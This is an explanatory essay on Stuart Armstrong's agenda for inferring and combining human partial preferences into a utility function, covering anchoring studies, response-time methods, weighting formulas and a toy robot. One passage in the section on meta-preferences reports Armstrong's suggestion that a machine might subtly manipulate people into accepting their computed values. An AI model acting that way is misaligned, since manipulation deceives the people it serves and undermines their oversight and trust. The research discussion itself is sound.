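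In practice, Armstrong expects one or two questions to change the man's attitude to the violin and spoil any later answers. An observer would have to infer the rest from how the man prices other objects at different times of day. A reader objected that people's opinions usually become more valid with longer thought, so the first answers might be the less valid ones. A first reaction is better evidence of what the man wants now, while an answer after an hour's thought may be better evidence of what he would be glad to have bought. Armstrong's theory is about the man's present preferences, so it favours the first reaction unless he wants to be guided by reflection.

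### The relic in Notre-Dame

Some short questions prompt a lot of thought. For example, the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. Should they go in?

Armstrong describes how he might answer. He doubts that the relic is genuine, but he values it as a medieval object and cares about the millions of people who would miss it. He reminds himself that he doesn't miss treasures lost long ago, so he may be overvaluing this one because it still exists. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as roughly equal to one certain death. He counts firefighters' deaths a little less than bystanders' because firefighters accept risks as part of their job, but he also considers that they are probably young and have a lot of life to lose. He concludes that the relic isn't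 worth it, and adds that a lower risk or a more treasured object would change his mind.

He calls this answer *composite*. It contains several partial preferences, such as the one for preserving old objects, and several *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how to reason with them. His wish to avoid status quo bias is a meta-preference. An observer should record all of these but not the verdict against sending in the firefighters, which is not a partial preference because he did not reach it within any single model.

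Someone else might answer at once that no mere object is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is worth one life or ten. Each of these is a *simple* partial preference, with one model and one comparison. The same question can therefore produce one partial preference in one person and several in another, and an observer who hears only "no" cannot tell which. Leaving out the verdict also loses information, because Armstrong's reasoning determined which considerations came up at all, and he treats that selection as a meta-preference too.

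### Conditions, fears and mistakes

A reader pointed out that he might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, although $J$ cannot be positive in both directions. Armstrong replied that this is a *conditional* preference, like wanting to eat something one has not eaten yet this week. The contradiction disappears once the model includes which fruit the reader ate the day before. The reader accepted this but was not reassured, because he had overlooked the condition himself and wondered what else a formal model of people's preferences might leave out.

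Ruth might have the meta-preference that, if she hears a convincing argument for something, she wants to prefer it. Taken literally, this would allow a machine to give her a ten-hour argument and count the resulting preference among her present ones. Armstrong therefore accepts a condition only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate her can fulfil it. He would also give a conditional preference more weight if it fits a consistent picture of who she is or wants to be.

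Gut reactions that a person rejects are harder to deal with. Philosophers call an automatic, belief-like reaction an *alief*, and Armstrong suggests treating aliefs as subconscious partial preferences. People who flinch from a fire are usually content to keep flinching. But someone who is afraid of flying may wish she weren't. She then has a partial preference against boarding and a meta-preference against that preference. The meta-preference can reduce the weight of the fear without removing it. On a roller coaster, people endorse some of their fear. They don't want to be too frightened to get on, but they would be disappointed if the ride felt perfectly safe.

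Armstrong is stricter about preferences that rest on mistaken beliefs. If a man wants to go out with a woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, Armstrong counts happiness and respect as his preferences. If the relationship would bring neither, a machine serving him should steer him away from her. A preference that rests on the belief that trees can think becomes a preference about what to do if trees could think. Armstrong applies the same rule to people who imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them for years, when they would soon get used to it. He corrects only factual mistakes, so a cruel man with accurate beliefs will have a cruel utility function.

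This works when the man's reasons are as clear as in the example. If he also wants to be with her for its own sake, correcting his beliefs removes only part of the preference. People often don't know how much of a wish depends on what they expect from it. To find out, someone would have to ask him whether he would still want to be with her if he knew she would make him unhappy, which is another hypothetical question.

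### Does the question create the preference?

In an online discussion about whether human values exist, a commenter objected that Armstrong's theory assumes the mental models already exist. He said that before anyone offers him tea or coffee, he has no model of the choice and no preference. When someone makes the offer, he invents a model, perhaps picturing a large coffee and a small tea, and chooses between those. If the offer were worded differently, he would picture something different. He thought Armstrong had only moved the difficulty from values to mental models, which might be no more stable.

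Psychologists call preferences that people form while answering *constructed preferences*. The best-known evidence concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first wrote down whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number unrelated to the products. They then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could turn one of their answers into a real purchase.

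The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16, though they had no good reason to differ so much. Yet over 95% of the students ranked the products the same way, valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues also found that the order of questions affects people's answers. Ninety students listened to an unpleasant sound and then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some answered in that order and others in reverse, so everyone priced the 300-second sound second. Students who had started with 100 seconds wanted $5.56 for the 300-second sound, while those who had started with 600 wanted $3.65. Their first prices had been fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600, but the first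 group then adjusted upwards and the second downwards.

In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds. After each one, they considered whether they would listen to it again for a suggested price, and then stated the lowest payment they would accept. One group saw prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. Both groups had seen all three prices by the time they priced the last sound, but the first group asked for 45 cents to hear it again and the second asked for 63. The first price still influenced them more than the most recent one.

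### How well the experiments have held up

*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the purchase experiment in a laboratory with computer-generated random numbers and found no effect on what students would pay. When students set selling prices instead, the effect was significant for one of six products. When they priced lotteries, there was no effect.

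Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested the anchoring effect again and found it, mostly in a weaker form. In their first study, each extra dollar in the random number raised the average offer by 19 cents. They also tested whether earlier results had differed because of the source of the numbers (social security cards or a shuffled deck), the setting (a class or a laboratory), or what the teacher called the exercise (a lesson or an experiment). None of these explained the difference.

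| Experiment | Students | Correlation between number and offer, by product | Keyboard, lowest numbers | Keyboard, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2003 | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 | $16 | $56 |
| Laboratory, 2012 | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 | $31 | $28 |
| Class and laboratory, 2019 | 116 | 0.12 to 0.41 | $37 | $48 |
| Class, 2019 | 82 | 0.13 to 0.46 | $27 | $55 |

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measured effects, found that anchors had a large overall effect on judgements, about 0.8 standard deviations. But effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had money at stake, and the keyboard experiment had both features. The evidence on question order is thinner. It comes from small groups at one university, and Yoon and colleagues report that a 2014 attempt by Maniadis, Tufano and List to replicate an anchoring experiment with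 unpleasant sounds failed.

An irrelevant number probably does shift people's prices somewhat, but the threefold differences in the original experiment are a poor guide to how much. Armstrong also needs more than prices. The 90 students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste, and the numbers that had shifted their prices had no detectable effect on this ranking, though a sample of 90 could miss a small effect. Together with the stable ranking of keyboards and wines, this result suggests that the direction of a partial preference is more stable than its strength, at least when strength is measured in money.

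Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person has a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. She will refuse it at $50 however the seller words the offer, but at $25 the wording may determine whether she buys it. On this account, the reader's objection is right about tea and coffee if the reader likes them about equally, but wrong about tea and seawater. When the range is wide, the undecided cases can matter a great deal, for example when someone has to say how much risk firefighters should take to save a relic.

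### What Armstrong's replies leave open

Armstrong answered the tea-or-coffee objection by saying that the reader has other preferences to draw on, including tastes, a general liking for pleasure and views about how to handle unfamiliar choices. When another reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong replied "a bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and how they vary with the wording is itself information about the person.

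Armstrong has a stronger reply, because he defines Ruth's preferences by what she would think in response to each question. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Ruth can likewise be disposed to prefer tea even if nobody ever asks her. So it doesn't matter that the question creates the model. It also doesn't matter if she later invents reasons for a random answer and sticks to it, because each hypothetical question is treated as the first she is asked, with no earlier answer to be consistent with.

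The observer must still decide how much each question should count. Suppose Ruth chooses tea in nine out of ten questions that mention warmth, and in one out of ten that mention staying awake. If 70 questions on a list of 100 mention warmth and 30 mention staying awake, she chooses tea 66 times. With the proportions reversed, she chooses it 34 times. Her disposition is the same for both lists, and both consist of short, honest questions. How Ruth answers each question is a fact about her, but the observer chooses the mix of questions, and that choice is a further normative assumption.

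Armstrong hopes that her meta-preferences will settle much of this. She may want her choices to reflect how she feels in the evening, or think that a drink's effect on her sleep should count for more than its warmth. An observer would have to ask her, and she might give a different answer in the morning.

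## How partial preferences are weighted and combined

Suppose an observer has chosen what to ask Ruth and has her answers. She prefers tea to coffee in one of her mental models because tea is soothing, and coffee to tea in another because coffee keeps her awake. To know which drink to serve, the observer also needs to know how strongly she holds each preference. Armstrong calls this strength the *weight* of a partial preference. He wants to combine all of a person's weighted partial preferences into one utility function. He gave up his first method after it assigned equal utility to two situations when the person had ranked one above the other.

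### What a weight measures

A weight records how intense a preference is within its own mental model. If Ruth's preference for something soothing has a weight of 6 and her preference for staying awake has a weight of 4, tea wins by 2. A machine would serve her the same drink if the weights were 60 and 40. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number, like rescaling rewards, never changes which option is best. We therefore can't use Ruth's weights to tell whether she wants tea more than her sister does. Armstrong's agenda leaves open how to combine different people's utility functions.

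In *Toy model piece #5*, from September 2019, Armstrong uses a weight to measure both how much better one situation is than another and how much the person minds if the final utility function gets the two in the wrong order. These can differ, as when a skating judge thinks the best skater was only slightly better than the runner-up but still insists that she take first place. Armstrong grants that the two could differ for agents in general, but he uses one number for both because he thinks they usually go together in people.

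He proposes finding the weights by asking about the same comparison in many wordings. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which he posted a month later, illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Its answers vary with the wording, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. The robot feels less strongly about eggs, so each egg weight is 3 lower than the corresponding cube weight.

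| Preference | Cubes | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over the floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over the conveyor belt | 2 | none |

The last egg weight would be −1, but weights can't be negative, so the robot has no such preference about eggs. It also dislikes seeing any object move one step along the belt towards the exit, with a weight of 1. These weights are slightly inconsistent. Moving a cube from the wrong bin to the floor and then to the right bin should be worth 12 + 12 = 24, but the robot gives the direct comparison a weight of 20.

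Averaging over many wordings removes random variation but doesn't correct a distorted scale. A commenter on the post pointed out that when some things matter thousands of times as much as others, people have trouble using one scale consistently and don't notice it. Someone who rates losing an umbrella at 2 out of 10 and losing her job at 9 probably doesn't mean that the job matters only four and a half times as much as the umbrella. The commenter wanted a model that learns about such errors from evidence other than survey answers.

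Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven or conscious plants, because the words people use to think about them may no longer fit. A conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in the usual sense. He says treating the weight as more uncertain would have the same effect. Someone with such a preference may be completely certain, and may care more about heaven than about anything on earth. Armstrong acknowledges that lowering the weight is then an assumption of the procedure and does not come from her.

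### Prices and response times

Economists usually measure the intensity of a preference by what a person would pay. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) uses an auction for chocolate in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding more than the chocolate is worth to you risks overpaying, and bidding less risks losing it at a price you would gladly have paid, so the best bid is what it is worth to you. If Ruth bids €4 for milk chocolate and €2 for dark, milk chocolate appears to be worth twice as much to her.

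But a bid is still behaviour, and Armstrong built the example around the idea that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her actions. A €4 bid for the milk chocolate could mean that Ruth values it at €4, or that she values it at €3 and is swayed by the wrapper. Irrelevant numbers also seem to shift the prices people give more easily than their rankings, and many partial preferences, such as a wish to be a loyal friend, have no natural price.

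Psychologists have long known that people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, used this to solve a problem with noisy choices. Suppose Ruth orders tea 60% of the time. This normally suggests that she prefers tea on average, but whether she does depends on the noise. Tea might be better for her by 1 unit on six days out of ten, and coffee better by 3 units on the other four. Coffee would then be better on average by 0.6 units.

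Response times can tell these cases apart. Let $p$ be the share of her orders that are for tea, and let $F_{\text{tea}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{coffee}}(t)$ be the shares of her tea and coffee orders that take her at most $t$ seconds. If

$$p\,F_{\text{tea}}(t) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,F_{\text{coffee}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then tea is at least as good for her on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Quick decisions come from large differences on the day. The condition therefore means that large differences in favour of tea are at least as common as equally large ones in favour of coffee, so the average cannot favour coffee. If Ruth takes four seconds to order tea and one second to order coffee, the condition fails, because after two seconds she has placed all of her coffee orders and none of her tea orders. If the times are the other way round, it holds.

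If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal how a person would rank two options she has never had to choose between. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that their method predicts choices very accurately. The method relies on an assumption about the planner, that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. A coffee-lover who reliably picks the drink she likes least, and picks it faster the more she dislikes it, would satisfy the method's condition for preferring tea.

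Computer scientists have since used response times to learn rewards, mostly with the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a boundary on one side, and then chooses. The stronger her preference, the faster the balance drifts towards the option she likes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses boundaries at 1/2 and −1/2. With noise of standard size, the model gives these results:

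| Strength of preference | Picks the preferred option | Average time | Average choice divided by average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.121 | 8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.062 | 16 |

For the last column, the preferred option counts as 1 and the other as −1. The choices are nearly the same at strengths of 4 and 8, but the average response time halves. The ratio in the last column doubles whenever the strength doubles, so it measures intensity directly. An observer could therefore learn how strongly Ruth prefers tea even if she almost never orders anything else. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* also proves that a model given only a new person's choices cannot in general adapt to rewards unlike those it was trained on, and shows that adding response times removes this obstacle.

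*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and response times in a similar way to learn from fewer questions. Errors in the model of response times could distort the inferred rewards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training objective that is insensitive to small errors of this kind.

A cautious person sets her boundaries further apart and takes longer to answer, so her response times can't be compared directly with other people's. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one person. It ranks the answers in each group from fastest to slowest and looks for utilities under which faster answers correspond to larger differences in utility. This can reveal preferences between options a person never compared. If Ruth prefers tea strongly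 to water but only slightly to coffee, she must prefer coffee to water. In a test where both the people and the response times were simulated, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match a standard method that uses only choices.

This approach suits Armstrong's purpose fairly well, since he needs only the ratios between one person's weights. But his hypothetical questions vary much more than the comparisons in these studies, and a question about the rights of Neanderthals takes longer to read than one about tea. Very strong preferences are also hard to tell apart, because reaction time limits how fast anyone can answer. Ruth would choose tea over seawater about as quickly as she would choose her sister's life over a cup of tea.

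### Turning a chain into numbers

A partial preference ranks worlds in separate chains, but a utility function must assign a number to every world. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is easy to transfer to another agent or situation, and because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself.

In the preorder version of July 2019, neighbouring worlds in a chain have values 2 apart, and each chain is centred on zero. A chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. Worlds that the preference does not rank get 0, so the chain as a whole is neither better nor worse than those worlds. In the later version, which defines a partial preference as a map to a slightly worse world, the best and worst worlds in each chain are 1 apart. If the worst world gets 0, a chain of four worlds gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

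Both versions have odd consequences when chains differ in length. In the preorder version, longer chains spread over a wider range, and in the later version, each step in a longer chain counts for less. For example, if someone prefers more people, the later version gives an extra person a weight of 1/3,000 in a village that can hold 3,000, but only one trillionth on an Earth that can hold a trillion. The extra villager then counts about 333 million times as much, which someone who thinks "the more people, the better" may not intend.

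A reader found a related problem in the preorder version. He imagined seven worlds in two chains, $A < B < C < D$ and $X < Y < Z$. Their utilities are

$$A=-3,\quad X=-2,\quad B=-1,\quad Y=0,\quad C=1,\quad Z=2,\quad D=3.$$

He then added two copies of $X$ that differ from it only in the position of one atom, and supposed that the person very slightly prefers $X$ to the first copy and the first copy to the second. The second chain now has five worlds, with values from −4 to 4. This trivial distinction at the bottom of the chain raises its top world, $Z$, from 2 to 4, so $Z$ overtakes $D$, the top world of the other chain.

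Armstrong replied that a partial preference represents a single mental model in which every step counts equally. A preference about an atom's position would belong to a separate partial preference with a very low weight, so it could not affect $Z$ and $D$. The reader wondered whether this only postponed the work until the partial preferences are combined, and Armstrong agreed that it did. The reader also suggested a formula that makes the steps in a chain proportional to their strength, which Armstrong liked. On its own, the formula does not fix the example, because the chain's total length is still twice the number of steps. Each near-copy therefore still lengthens the chain, and $Z$ stays above $D$.

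The later version fixes the length of each chain, so near-copies cannot stretch it, but they can still shift the positions of worlds within it. If both chains are centred on zero, $Y$ starts at 0 and $C$ at 1/6. Adding the two copies of $X$ moves $Y$ up to 1/4, above $C$. Armstrong's reply is therefore still needed, and it requires an observer to recognise which distinctions belong to which mental model.

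The commenter who contrasted social connection in good times with safety nets in extreme poverty also objected to the numbers. If each chain has four worlds, scores in both run from −3 to 3, so the best impoverished world gets 3, the least sociable prosperous one gets −3, and the two groups have the same average. Armstrong's third preference, for having basic needs met, adds its weight to the score of every prosperous world and subtracts it from the score of every impoverished one. To put every prosperous world above every impoverished one, this preference needs more than three times the weight of the others. Such a weight is plausible for poverty, but it means the weights have to correct a ranking that nobody intended.

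### A common scale

Weights only make sense if the utilities they multiply are on comparable scales. For a time, Armstrong used *mean-max normalisation*, which divides each utility function by the gap between the best world and the average world. He tested it on a group of 100 people, of whom any number $n$ from 0 to 100 may be smiling. One preference is for more smiles. The other finds it creepy if almost everyone smiles, and gets stronger with each smile from the 95th on:

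$$U_1(n) = 2n - 100, \qquad U_2(n) = 2\min(94-n,\,0).$$

The average of $U_1$ is 0 and its maximum is 100, a gap of 100. $U_2$ is zero for most values of $n$, so its average is only 42/101 below its maximum, and dividing by this small gap enlarges $U_2$ greatly. With equal weights, the best world has 94 smiles, because a 95th would add 0.02 through the first preference and subtract about 4.8 through the second. The best world still has 94 smiles as long as the second preference's weight is more than about 1/240 of the first's.

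If both preferences are reversed, so that smiles are bad but a world in which nearly everyone smiles is good, the best world under equal weights now has no smiles. The preference for near-universal smiling needs 1.93 times the weight of the other to make 100 smiles the best outcome.

Armstrong defends this asymmetry because a preference for avoiding a few worlds leaves nearly all the others open and so seldom conflicts with other preferences, whereas a preference for one particular world rules out all the rest. He thinks the first kind should prevail more easily. This is a reasonable principle for reaching compromises, but a weight is supposed to measure how strongly the person feels, not how much a preference obstructs others.

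### Why Armstrong stopped adding

After putting the utilities on a common scale, Armstrong at first multiplied each by its weight and added the results. He changed his mind because of an example in *Toy model piece #5*. A person has five partial preferences about situations A to E, each with a weight of 1. She prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E. Each preference adds 1/2 to the preferred situation and subtracts 1/2 from the other.

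| Situation | Adding | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

Adding gives A and B equal scores, although the only preference that compares them directly favours A. B scores as high as A because she prefers it to three other situations, two of which she never compared with A. If she also preferred B to a sixth situation, B would score higher than A. Adding also makes the gap between A and C too large. Her preferences for A over B and for B over C already put A ahead of C by 1. Her direct preference for A over C has a weight of only 1, so it gives no reason to widen the gap, but adding it raises the gap to 2.

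In the new method, each weight is a target for the distance between two situations. Armstrong looks for the utility function that misses the targets by as little as possible. If $\hat U_i$ is the normalised utility for partial preference $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, he minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \times \text{average of } \big[\,w_i\big(\hat U_i(H) - \hat U_i(G)\big) - \big(U(H) - U(G)\big)\big]^2,$$

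where the average covers all pairs in which preference $i$ ranks $H$ above $G$. The weight appears twice because of its two jobs. Inside the brackets it sets the target distance, and in front of the average it determines how much a miss matters.

In the example, the target distances are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 1 from A to C, which cannot all be met. If the first two distances are both $x$, the third is $2x$, and the method minimises $2(1-x)^2 + (1-2x)^2$, which gives $x = 2/3$. A is then 4/3 above C, a compromise between 2, the sum of the first two targets, and 1, the target for the direct comparison. D and E are each 1 below B, since nothing else affects them.

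The method has one solution, up to adding a constant, for any group of situations connected by comparisons. If two groups are not connected, Armstrong gives them the same average, so the objection about good and bad worlds also applies to the new method. When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that no information distinguishes the groups, and that the choice works well when another preference later does distinguish them.

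### The robot's utility function

The full toy model applies this method to the sorting robot. Let a cube be worth $x$ in the right bin, 0 on the floor and $-x$ in the wrong bin. The three weights for cubes and bins were 20, 12 and 12, so the robot's utility function minimises

$$20\,(20-2x)^2 + 12\,(12-x)^2 + 12\,(12-x)^2,$$

which gives $x \approx 10.46$. This lies between the 10 implied by the first preference and the 12 implied by the other two. For eggs the result is about 8.60.

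The method does worse on the conveyor belt example. Since the robot has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs on the floor, these form two unconnected groups, and the method gives each an average of zero. An egg gets 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the four positions on the belt, and −2 when it leaves the room. So the robot gains by having an egg at the start of the belt, although its only preference about the belt was that eggs not move along it. Armstrong calls these values odd and says that common-sense values would start at 0 and go down to −4.

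He then adds meta-preferences, which change the weights before he runs the calculation again. One is that cubes and eggs should count alike, with a weight of 1. It lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. A weight of 1.5 or more would have made them equal. Another is that only preferences involving the bins should matter, with a weight of 2. The two preferences about the belt have weights of 2 and 1, so this removes them completely, along with the odd values they produced.

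A third meta-preference, about the method itself, is to reduce each weight by its standard deviation, because a preference that varies with the wording is less reliable. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 for the first cube preference and 2 for the other two, the weights drop from 19, 11 and 11 to 18, 9 and 9.

| Stage | Value of $x$ for cubes | Value of $x$ for eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 10.46 | 8.60 |
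| After the first two meta-preferences | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| After also subtracting the standard deviations | 9.00 | 8.40 |

Armstrong mixes the last row with the row above it, in proportions that depend on the weight of the third meta-preference and on a default weight for the standard method. The designer has to choose the default weight because the robot's preferences do not supply it.

Removing the belt preferences also affects what the robot does in strange situations. Suppose unrecognisable objects start to arrive, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If only the bins matter, it has no reason to press the button. With the belt preferences in place, it loses 4.44 whenever a cube leaves the room and 2 whenever an egg does. It might then lose 3.22 when an object that counts as half a cube and half an egg leaves, so a cautious robot would press the button. A preference that looks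 like noise in ordinary sorting can therefore determine how the robot acts in strange situations.

The model shows that the whole calculation can be done, but Armstrong had to invent the robot because he could not find a real machine with suitable overlapping models. He also assumed that the robot's internal terms refer to the right objects. *A possible preference algorithm*, which he posted in April 2021, returns to the subject and links back to the toy model and to *Toy model piece #4*.

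### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong arranges people's meta-preferences in levels. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences at lower levels, and the procedure works from the top level down. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower one. For example, if Ruth has a vague wish to treat everyone equally and a strong love for her sister, the wish will reduce the weight of her love only slightly.

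The levels prevent a preference from repeatedly changing its own weight. Without them, "I want a simple moral system" could keep increasing its own weight, because it is itself a simple preference, and "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" could keep reducing its own. For the same reason, Ruth can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, since that is an instruction for how to do the calculation, but she can't ask for the final utility function to be simple, since that is a demand on the result.

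Some preferences do not fit into the levels. Many people reject values just because someone has imposed them. If a machine told Ruth what she really wants, she might well disagree for that reason alone, and she would disagree with any corrected version too. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more willing to accept the outcome. He has also suggested that a machine might subtly manipulate them into accepting it once its safety is fairly certain. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine less and rebel more.

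A more general doubt is whether people are good judges of how to combine their preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues that people often endorse principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. According to the post, Armstrong's scheme depends on such principles because it collects separate answers to short questions without an overall model of the person to keep them consistent. Ruth might sincerely say that only her considered preferences should count, as the robot did about its bins, without realising how many small pleasures this would remove.

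### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong distinguishes preferences about the world from *identity preferences*, which concern who a person is or what she does. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile and might need to be combined differently.

When preferences are summed, a large enough gain in one makes up for any loss in another. If Ruth wants to be an honest friend and also wants beautiful cities, enough beautiful cities would compensate her for becoming a liar. Armstrong suggests using a smoothed minimum for identity preferences. It stays close to the lowest of several values, so a high score for one preference cannot make up for a very low score for another, and it changes gradually where two values cross.

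The toy model has an example with two robots in one room. Before they start, the first robot cares equally about both robots' success, so its utility is the sum of its own score $U$ and the other robot's score $U'$. Once they are working, it does not want to fall behind, and its utility is roughly the smaller of $2U$ and $U + U'$. If it has scored 3 and the other robot 5, one more point for itself raises its utility from 6 to 8, while one more point for the other adds nothing. Once it is ahead, a point for either robot raises its utility equally.

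This leaves two different utility functions, depending on when someone asks. Armstrong's procedure needs a default rule for choosing between them, unless the robot has a meta-preference that settles it. For people, he says the exchange rates in their own minds should ultimately determine how to combine both kinds of preferences. He keeps the two kinds separate for now because he thinks a mistake here would be especially serious.

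### How much the formula decides

A critic can object that the choice of formula determines the result at least as much as the person does. The smiles example supports this. Suppose someone's dislike of near-universal smiling has 1/50 of the weight of her preference for more smiles. Under mean-max normalisation, the best world has 94 smiles. For the same person with the same weights, the best world has 100 smiles if we instead divide each utility function by the distance between its best and worst worlds, as Armstrong later did within chains. Under that formula, her dislike would need at least 6% of the weight of her preference for more smiles to have any effect.

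In the example with five preferences, addition puts D above C, while the new method puts C above D. The person never compared C and D. Armstrong could ask her to, and her answer would then directly influence the result. The formula matters most for pairs of worlds she hasn't compared, which will always be most pairs.

Armstrong admits that his procedure involves many arbitrary choices, but he hopes they won't matter much as long as every reasonable version avoids disasters. In one of his examples, preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth combine into a utility function that favours killing everyone. Most people also strongly prefer that everyone not be killed, and including that preference would push the result away from that outcome. He also thinks that preferences rarely contradict each other outright. For example, an altruist with violent impulses could satisfy both by doing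 charity work and playing aggressive computer games.

The new method is also less sensitive to some of these choices than addition is. If an observer counts two of the robot's cube preferences twice because he mistakes two wordings for separate preferences, the value of a cube in the right bin rises only from 10.46 to 10.75. The value can't go above 12, however often he repeats them. Under addition, every repetition would increase it by the same amount.

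This gives some reason to expect similar results from different versions when a person's preferences mostly agree, but less when they conflict. The preference against killing everyone protects people only if its weight is large enough on whatever scale the procedure uses, and Armstrong's reduction for extreme situations could lower that weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the deeper difficulty that some values may have no common scale. If Ruth's loyalty to her sister and her wish to see Rome have no common scale, she may well still give the observer a weight for each, but the ratio between the weights would not measure anything she felt before he asked.

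## Whether internal models escape the impossibility

An observer can weight and combine Ruth's partial preferences only if they can find out which ones she has. Her behaviour cannot establish this, since by Theorem 1 it fits every reward function. Armstrong argues that her mental models can, because the theorem covers what people do and not how their brains arrive at it. But the proof applies equally to a complete record of a brain. Armstrong removes the ambiguity only by deciding to count certain events in the brain as preferences.

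### Four premises

Armstrong's argument has four premises:

1. The theorem uses a person's policy as its only evidence about what she wants.
2. Her mental models are further facts about her brain, and another person with the same policy could have different ones.
3. The comparisons people make within their mental models count as their preferences.
4. An observer can find out what those comparisons are.

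The premise about the theorem follows from its definitions. Neuroscience could support or refute the claims that mental models are further facts and that observers can read them. But no experiment could show that the comparisons count as preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that counting them as preferences is a choice that nothing in the universe requires.

### Alice's poker hand

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how looking inside could help. Alice is playing Bob at Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Her three kings and two tens lose only if Bob holds the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have. But he has been playing as if his hand were extremely strong.

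Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. One explanation is that she wants money and, judging Bob's hand by the cards, expects to win. Another is that she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and, judging his hand by his confidence, expects to lose. The rewards in the two explanations are exact opposites, but so are her beliefs about who will win, so both lead her to call. In both, Alice pursues what she wants, which makes this case more ordinary than that of the coffee-lover who always picks the drink she likes least.

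Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. The money program uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning and calls if it is above one half. The love program uses Bob's behaviour to estimate the chance and calls if it is below one half. If all of Bob's possible hands are equally likely, the money program's estimate is 989/990, or 99.9%. If Bob's confidence lowers the love program's estimate to, say, 20%, both programs call.

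Anyone who reads the two programs can see the difference. But so can anyone who watches them play more hands:

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Money program | Love program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
| Strong | Hesitant | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Weak | Hesitant | Fold | Fold |

The programs therefore have different policies, and the example illustrates the theorem only if we look at a single hand. Armstrong accepts this in a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but replies that there could still be an Alice who wants Bob but acts like the money-lover in every situation, including when Bob flirts with her, when she confides in her closest friends and when she glimpses his cards. She would not fit anyone's idea of a human being, but she is a possible agent.

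Two programs with the same policy are easy to write. Let $w$ be Alice's chance of winning, estimated from the cards. One program calculates $v = w - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and calls if $v$ is positive. The other calculates $v = \tfrac{1}{2} - w$ and calls if $v$ is negative. They always make the same decision, so only someone who reads the code can tell which one is running. In the second program, $v$ rises with Bob's chance of winning. If $v$ is how much Alice wants to call, she loves Bob and always acts against her own wishes. If $v$ is how much she dreads calling, she wants money and acts sensibly. The code does not determine which interpretation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann add a similar caution about their own example, which works only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

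### Three levels of access

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. An observer with *black-box access* knows only the agent's policy, which is how it responds to every input. *White-box access* adds the agent's algorithm, with all its steps and connections but without meaningful names for its parts. *Structured white-box access* adds what the parts mean, such as which of them represent beliefs, which represent preferences and which select actions.

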